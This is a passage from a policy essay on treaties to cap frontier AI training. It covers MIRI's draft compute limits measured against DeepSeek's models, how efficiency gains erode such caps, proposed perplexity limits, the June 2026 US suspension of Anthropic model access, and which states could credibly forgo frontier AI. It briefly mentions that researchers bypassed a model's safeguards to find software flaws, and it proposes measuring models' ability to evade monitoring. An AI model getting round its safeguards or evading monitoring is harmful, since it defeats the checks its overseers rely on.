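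DeepSeek found such methods, using chips that the export controls allowed at the time. But the controls still had an effect. In 2026 the company had too few high-end chips to serve V4 Pro at full capacity, and it was well behind the frontier on difficult tasks. V3 is therefore evidence that a skilled team can build a good model despite chip controls, but weaker evidence that it can take the lead.

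### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, is much stricter. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task) until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its technical body's decisions.

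| What the draft regulates | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Chips outside declared facilities | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one cluster |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely, but anyone trying to break the ban would need a much larger cluster or years of training.

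Each member would have to give the technical body a register of its larger clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Each member would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. For training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval, after checking that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

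The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything the technical body prohibited. To check compliance, the two leading powers would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations.

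Other proposals do not cap training compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project heading for dominance. Their nonproliferation measures aim mainly to keep chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is closer to Belfield's plan. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits and use their control over the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

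### DeepSeek's models against the thresholds

The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk. The Act does not ban such models, but it requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The table compares this threshold and MIRI's cap with models from several countries.

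| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's cap | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 | No |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.8 | No |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.7 | No |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 | Yes |
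| Grok 4 (United States) | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 | Yes |

By this count, DeepSeek could come close to the frontier in January 2025 without reaching the level of compute at which European law presumes systemic risk. V4 Pro is 3% below that level, but the figure covers only pre-training, so a full count might put it above. MIRI's cap, by contrast, would have banned every model in the table. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it slightly below the compute DeepSeek had used for V3.

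A cap that low has to be enforced against small projects. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have cost about $1.6 million and taken its cluster 16 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 weaker chips is in the uncertain range, so the treaty would depend heavily on its register of chips.

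The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer gains no room under the cap by using 8-bit arithmetic, one of the ways DeepSeek saved compute. Counting operations in full cannot offset the savings from mixture of experts, which DeepSeek also used, because that method reduces the number of operations.

A more awkward gap is that the final version of R1 would have fit under the draft's limit on further training of an existing model. DeepSeek used 41,000 chip-hours to train it from V3's base model. At the rate the same chips achieved in V3's pre-training, that is about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, half the limit. R1-Zero, the earlier experiment, would have been slightly over the limit by the same calculation. A team that already knew the method could therefore repeat one of the largest recent advances in reasoning without exceeding the limit, and only the inspectors and the list of approved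 methods could stop it.

### How a cap ages

A cap in FLOP limits how much a developer computes, but the same amount of computing yields a better model every year. If training becomes more efficient at a steady rate, the time before a banned capability fits under the cap is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If a capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and the cap is 10<sup>24</sup>, efficiency has to improve a hundredfold before anyone can reach that capability legally.

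| Yearly gain | Whose estimate | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The rate Scher and colleagues use | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, with post-training | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | A separate MIRI post on catching up | 1.1 |

The limit on chips would also become less effective over time. If efficiency tripled each year, a cluster of 16 H100s could do after two and a half years what once took 256, and the treaty would have to lower its limit to a single chip to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

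DeepSeek is an example of how quickly a compute cap can become outdated. An agreement banning training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in July 2024 would have stopped Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost four times as much. By December, DeepSeek had trained a model at least as good with a third of the permitted compute, so the cap would have delayed models of that quality by five months. This comparison overstates how fast methods were improving, because Meta had chosen not to use mixture of experts, but a cap would still have to account for whatever method the most efficient developer used.

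The formula assumes that efficiency improves as fast under a cap as without one, which may be wrong in either direction. Some of the largest past gains appeared only in large training runs, so developers confined to small ones might benefit less from them or fail to notice them. Some capabilities may also need a minimum amount of compute, whatever the method. But developers could train on the output of existing stronger models, which would help them catch up faster than better algorithms alone would.

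Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery under a treaty might come with little warning. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly from AI.

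### How much compute new methods need

A cap would stay effective for longer if it also kept researchers from finding better methods. To test whether it would, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in pre-training Llama 3, V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained, and noted the speed of their hardware.

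Many important ideas needed very little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and each model needed only one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could test without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing a model's training among chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

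Barnett then found that about half the innovations would still have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which is a five-hundredth of MIRI's cap. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s per project. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that the same is true of American export controls on rival states.

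The method leaves out failed experiments, which can use far more compute than the published successes. It also leaves out later tests of whether an idea works in a large model, and the Swiss team's trouble with 8-bit arithmetic shows how much can go wrong at that stage. Innovations at closed companies may also have needed more compute. But researchers with a fixed compute allowance would economize, so a cap might block fewer ideas than the count suggests.

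DeepSeek's own 8-bit trials support Barnett's conclusion. The larger one took about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well below MIRI's cap. The cap would not have stopped it, though inspectors could have because the method was new. However, the compute needed to develop innovations may be growing. Among those that took a measurable amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would begin to hinder research.

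### Lower caps, research bans and chip controls

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. If training became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP over four years to offset the gain. That much computing would cost about $20,000 at DeepSeek's rental price, which almost any university department could afford. Each reduction would also outlaw work that had been legal the year before.

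Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, likewise argues that caps need support from other laws. They are right that progress can continue through algorithms if only compute is limited. DeepSeek's report on V3, which explains in detail how to train a strong model cheaply, is the kind of publication the restrictions are meant to prevent.

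One precedent is an American law of 1946 that made information about designing and producing atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private person produced it, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also hope to rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. However, knowledge of AI methods is already much more widespread than knowledge of the bomb was in 1946. Motif wrote its own optimizer and low-level software with fewer than 30 employees, so inspectors would have to watch small start-ups as well as famous laboratories.

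Another option is to control chips and pay less attention to individual training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slower links, but Nvidia had only cut the speed of those links by about half, and the proposed restriction would be far more severe. Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart examined still needed years of development in 2024.

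Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap all the compute a company spends on making its models more capable. This would cover much more than a cap on single training runs, since final runs took only about 10% to 23% of research compute at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. Companies could still use the rest of their chips for safety research and serving customers. Capabilities work is hard to distinguish from these other uses, and Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

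### Limiting capability directly

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

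Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as training becomes more efficient. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a developer reaches the limit with a tenth of the compute. The developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before the model passes the limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty.

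Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to basing a limit on pre-training loss, from which perplexity is calculated, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

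DeepSeek's models support Kaplan's argument. R1-Zero had the same pre-training as V3's base model, but reinforcement learning made it far better at competition mathematics. A limit on pre-training loss that allowed V3 would also have allowed R1.

Kaplan also argued that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Companies could also cheat easily by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but poor at predicting ordinary text. They consider a perplexity limit better than nothing but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

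Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These properties are closer to what people fear, but developers can measure them reliably only once the model exists. Capability limits would also be harder for outsiders to verify than a count of chips, because inspectors would need access to the model and assurance that the developer had not hidden any of its abilities.

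### Containing today's capabilities or stopping the next ones

How much DeepSeek's efficiency undermines these agreements depends on their aim. One aim is to keep more states and companies from acquiring dangerous capabilities that the leaders already have. Every efficiency gain makes this harder by reducing the compute needed to copy a known result. Z.ai came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in hacking within five to seven months. A cap meant to prevent this kind of catching up would need to be far below the compute the leader had used, and to keep falling.

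The other aim is to stop anyone, including the leaders, from going beyond the present frontier. A cap has more margin for this aim, because a developer restricted to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need methods 500 times as efficient as xAI's just to match Grok 4 with a new model. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.7 years if it rose tenfold each year, and limits on research might add to the delay. The more immediate danger is that a leader would use reinforcement learning to improve a model it already had, as DeepSeek did with V3. An agreement with this aim must therefore firmly control post-training and bind the companies that hold the strongest models.

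A limit on training cannot recall weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight, already exceeded their cap by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody could stop people from using the open-weight ones. Their limit on chips would not always help either, because V3 and R1 each take up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, roughly half the memory of the 16 H100s that anyone could own without inspection. If simply running a published model were dangerous enough, governments would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as what they trained, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require much more intrusive controls.

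## Which states could credibly be asked to forgo frontier AI

The agreements that Belfield and MIRI drafted would hold nearly every member to the same limits, although the members would be giving up very different things. A request to forgo frontier AI is credible if it passes three tests:

1. Capability: the state could otherwise build the technology, so its promise means something.
2. Verification: other states could check whether it complies.
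3. Delivery: the state would actually receive what others offered it in return.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty passed each test in part, but AI differs from nuclear weapons on all three.

### How the nuclear treaty compares

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and asked all others to forgo them. Most signatories gave up nothing, because they could not have built a bomb, but Sweden had researched one for some twenty years and gave up a real option. A capable state would give up more by forgoing frontier AI, and would have more trouble reversing the decision. It could return to a nuclear programme after twenty years and still build a weapon as destructive as those of 1945. After a two-year pause in AI development, it would be behind the frontier unless the leaders had also paused, and its engineers would probably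 have left.

The nuclear treaty relies on international inspectors for verification. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states had never before accepted so much control by an international body. Finke thinks they accepted it because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Many AI researchers have compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, but few governments have acted as if they agreed.

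The technical side is more promising. Belfield describes how an inspector could send a coded challenge to a chip and time the reply, which would arrive late if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless their certificate is regularly renewed, or that need approval from several states before a large training run can start. However, the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Nuclear inspectors mostly need to know how much material a state has and where it is, while AI inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

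Members may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to complete. If an outsider obtained enough chips to train at the agreed limit, this notice period would let members resume training before the outsider overtook them. A middle power that left would probably need much longer than four months to become a threat, because the remaining members could refuse to sell it chips.

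Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised the other members help with civil nuclear energy and negotiations on disarmament. Many members received the help, but none of the five powers has disarmed. Critics still object to the division between states that may have the bomb and states that may not, and Belfield expects the same objection to a treaty on chips. A promise of access to AI would also be harder to rely on than a promise of nuclear energy. A reactor runs for decades and its owner can store fuel, but access to an AI model on someone else's computers can't be stored, and the provider can end it within hours.

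### The access cut of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations defending computer systems. Anthropic had recently extended its Mythos programme to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order covered even the company's foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany,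 Britain, Japan or Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and was still discussing Mythos access for its international partners with officials. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's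 request.

The episode is only indirect evidence about a treaty, since Washington had not promised anyone access. Washington also relented quickly. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But if one American company had a model that nobody could match, Washington could deny foreigners access for much longer.

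The motive also casts doubt on any offer of assured access. Allies lost access because officials were worried about misuse, although nobody meant to punish them. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives the risk of distillation and a possible shortage of computing power as two other reasons for American companies and officials to favour trusted or domestic customers. A future American government could sincerely promise access and still find a reason to withdraw it.

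In April the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organizations to 120, according to ORF Middle East. In May a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, warned parliament not to assume that the country would always get frontier models early.

Forethought suggests ways to make access harder to withdraw. A state could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that the supplier would lose a great deal by leaving, or buy shares in the developers. Hosting would not have protected access from the June order if an American company ran the data centre, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. A state would be safer with its own copy of the model's weights, but it would then have the technology that the bargain was meant to contain.

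### Sorting the states

The table applies the three tests to six groups. The placings are judgements based on the evidence for each country, and several are open to dispute.

| States | Capability | Verification | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Both can build | Hard, because each would need to inspect the other | Depends on the other's restraint |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Doubtful alone, possible together | Fairly easy while they import AI chips | Better than most, because they supply essential parts |
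| France, Canada, United Kingdom | Doubtful alone, possible together | Fairly easy | Weak, since allies had no exemption in June |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Money and energy, but no frontier team | Easy while chips come from the United States | Depends on Washington |
| India | Unlikely soon | Possible if India admits inspectors | Weak without equal terms |
| Most other states | None | Easy, because there is little to inspect | Matters little so far |

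Only the United States and China clearly pass the capability test, and other states would want them to show restraint first. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI treaty could make a similar exception for the leading states if it aimed only to keep dangerous models from spreading to more states. If it aimed to stop anyone from building superintelligence, a promise from France would achieve almost nothing while American companies kept trying to build it.

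Neither leading power could easily enforce the other's promise. Finke assumes a pessimistic case in which signatories cannot shut down one another's data centres, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States is still months ahead of China and may see little reason to give up its advantage until it feels as vulnerable as the superpowers did then.

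**Makers of essential parts.** According to Belfield, an agreement on chips would need the cooperation of only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The last four could do more for an agreement by refusing to supply outsiders than by promising not to train models. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it is not a member of the United Nations, but international inspectors already visit its nuclear sites.

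South Korea and Japan might object to being treated only as suppliers. South Korea could just as well be grouped with France, because it has a $3.5 billion frontier programme to give up, even if that programme aims only to approach China's best models. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, nearly three times as many as South Korea's programme. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Noetra is building models mainly for robots and industry, so Japan might lose little from a ban on frontier language models.

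These countries look better placed to insist on delivery, because they could withhold parts if Washington withheld models. The post *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that they probably would not, because a country has leverage only if it can endure American retaliation, which could extend to trade or defence. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology.

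France and Canada have capable labs in Mistral and Cohere, but Britain is harder to classify because Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the failure to keep it a major strategic loss. Much of the expertise is still in Britain, but an American company controls the work. A British promise to forgo frontier AI would therefore need to cover Google's research there, and the US government might object.

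All three could contribute as inspectors. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* proposes that middle powers serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties for verification. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests the leading models, though China might not accept a close American ally as neutral.

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the capital and energy for frontier data centres, but neither has shown that it can train a frontier model. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2. Both countries import their chips, so the United States could check on them more easily than on most states. Belfield expects them to resent limits on chip imports.

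The United Arab Emirates has already given up dealings with China, in a bargain that Chatham House describes as trading full technological independence for privileged access to American AI. The country did not give up frontier AI, and asking it not to use a $38 billion data centre for frontier training would be a much larger request.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory because five states could keep their nuclear weapons. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against selling to states without full inspections. India now has both nuclear weapons and much of the civil nuclear trade that other states received for renouncing them. It waited 34 years after its first test for the exemption, but an Indian government could reasonably conclude that the country had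 gained by refusing to sign.

India's AI models are well below the frontier, so on present evidence its promise to forgo frontier AI would be worth little more than one from a state with no prospect of building it. India belongs in a separate group because it has many engineers and a large home market, and its refusal could encourage others. It also has reason to want access to frontier models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called an emergency meeting with the central bank and others and described the threat as "unprecedented". India would probably object to a treaty that set up permanent classes of states, as it did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It would be more likely to accept one that put the same ceiling on everyone, including the United States and China.

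Most other states currently have no prospect of building frontier AI, so by promising not to, they would give up almost nothing and prevent almost nothing. Such a promise may matter more later, as better methods bring today's frontier within reach of smaller budgets. Belfield also warns of "compute havens", countries that would host chips for developers escaping regulation elsewhere, as tax havens host money. A promise not to host such data centres would be useful even from a state with no AI researchers.

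### The price of a promise

A state that is considering whether to build frontier AI has to weigh the chance of success against the cost. A simple formula gives the least it should accept for not trying:

minimum offer = (p × F − C) ÷ q

F is the frontier premium, meaning how much more the best systems are worth to the state than cheap alternatives. C is the cost of trying to build one, p is the state's own estimate of its chance of success, and q is the chance it sees of receiving what others have promised. If p × F is less than C, the state has no reason to build and should accept even a small offer. Some invented figures show what a belief can do:

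| What the state believes | F | p | C | q | Minimum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier is cheap | $100 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 70% | $70 billion |
| The frontier is expensive | $100 billion | 10% | $50 billion | 70% | Almost nothing |
| The frontier is cheap, but open-weight models are nearly as good | $20 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 70% | $13 billion |

The state in the first row asks for $70 billion even if it is wrong and would certainly have failed. The leaders may know this and refuse to pay, and then the talks collapse and the state starts building. If an event like the June cut lowers q to 50%, the price rises to $98 billion. Governments that mistakenly think their neighbours could secretly reach the frontier for a few million dollars will also want far more intrusive inspections before they sign.

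States that underestimate the cost of a frontier model can correct the mistake by trying to build one. South Korea's first contest persuaded officials that they needed about ten times as much money. Learning this should make a state willing to accept less in return for promising to forgo frontier AI. But companies and researchers who receive that money will lobby against giving it up. Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that such projects fail slowly. Ministers who have spent hundreds of millions are tempted to wait another year because admitting failure is embarrassing.

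Open-weight models reduce what a state gives up by not training its own frontier AI. It can still download a good model a few months later, and no foreign government can switch that model off. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work.

But the same download undermines the agreement. A state's promise not to train a dangerous model achieves little if that state, its neighbours and any criminal can soon download one for free. The members could forbid publication, but then the premium would rise, and states would want more in return for each promise. The members would have to replace the free download with assured access to closed models, an offer that the events of June 2026 put in doubt. Developers may stop publishing anyway. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and that Meta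 did the same with Muse Spark, partly for safety reasons.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The term "frontier premium" comes from *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. The paper argues that middle powers should choose their strategy according to the size of the premium and the speed of progress, and it combines these into four scenarios. "Chokepoint World" has fast progress and a large premium. Judging by their names, the other three appear to cover the remaining combinations. The last column applies the formula above to each scenario.

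| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Incentive to accept a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Access is worth most, but Washington has most reason to withhold it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access is valuable, but followers also have time to catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | States have little reason to build, but dangerous abilities spread quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | States give up least, and the leaders gain least from their promises |

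In Chokepoint World, a small group of companies uses huge amounts of computing power to pull ahead, prevents distillation and keeps its methods secret. The American government restricts the best systems as their military and hacking abilities grow. Few middle powers could build anything comparable, so most would give up little by promising not to. The problem for them would be a low q, the chance of receiving what they were promised. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise some of them to take a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

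Slow progress with a large premium would give governments time to learn whether a supplier kept its word, which should raise q. It would also let a joint project catch up with the frontier, which raises p. The price could rise or fall. If the premium were small, most states would have little reason to build or to pay for access, and the main difficulty would be keeping dangerous capabilities out of published models.

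Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that the two variables are linked and that the world may move between scenarios. An agreement that states joined because good models were free could weaken if the premium grew. In late 2026 the premium was small for ordinary business work, but in hacking the leaders were still months ahead.

### Import, keep a fallback or build together

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, advises middle powers to buy frontier AI rather than try to build it, which is the advice that fits best with a bargain. In *Import Imperatives* he argues that they lack the capital, energy, chips and researchers, and that the leaders' new data centres will leave them further behind. They still need the best models, because firms and armies with slightly weaker ones may lose to rivals. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could lead in adapting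 frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht separates three dangers for importers. Suppliers may raise prices, which a country can counter by keeping the ability to switch suppliers. They may ration access when computing power is short, so it helps to have several sources in different places. Or the suppliers' government may cut the country off entirely, which Leicht calls "a nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility. For this last danger, Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work, plus a weaker developer among close allies. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its dependence.

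*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for deliberately building weaker models. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel because the country had no iron ore and an efficient competitor next door. By 1981 the bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. According to the post, state-backed AI labs probably won't match the American ones, and access to American models should still come first. It presents the weaker models as a fallback that always works and that improves a country's position in negotiations.

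Steel is an imperfect comparison, because POSCO did not have to catch up with competitors whose methods improved severalfold every year. But a fallback would make a bargain easier to accept, as the state would lose less if the promised access failed. The agreement would have to permit one, which MIRI's cap on training would not. Inspectors would also worry that a fallback lab keeps together the chips and engineers a state would need to break its promise, much as a civil nuclear industry can bring a state closer to a bomb.

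The most ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build frontier AI together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the high cost of training, as European states did for CERN's particle accelerators, and then each run the model themselves. The post cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that "scale isn't everything".

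That evidence is weak, since Mistral's models were well below the frontier and DeepSeek's later ones fell behind. The post also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes people who have already moved to American companies. The memo behind the post, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), puts the computing power of the G7 countries without the United States at 79,000 H100s, against 1,079,000 for the United States. Both totals must be far too low, because Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million. If the ratio is roughly right, the six countries had about a fourteenth of the American total.

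A week after the June order, Leicht told Tom Reed in a podcast interview that a serious attempt by a group of allied democracies to build a frontier model would need something like $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Blackwell chips. The money is nearly 90,000 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, and the chips would provide roughly four times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion. He said that the countries could afford it, and that only their own frontier model would fully protect them if the frontier turned out to matter as much as some fear. But he thinks the attempt probably won't happen, because finance ministries would see no business case and Washington could block the chips. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that such a high price will become an excuse for doing nothing.

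Brookings recommends pooling on a smaller scale. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing power and data, but concentrate on uses such as power grids and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system. Brookings sees less point in paying to reproduce a general model when Chinese developers give away good ones. Even this smaller plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Europe's plans are much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money.

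A joint project would change how these countries are classified, because together they might pass the capability test that each fails alone. Their promise not to build frontier AI would then be valuable to other states, and they could ask for more in return. They would still need American chips, and Washington may not tolerate the attempt. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter warning members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Officials may never have sent the letter, but its wording could cover a European and Asian AI project as easily as a Chinese one.
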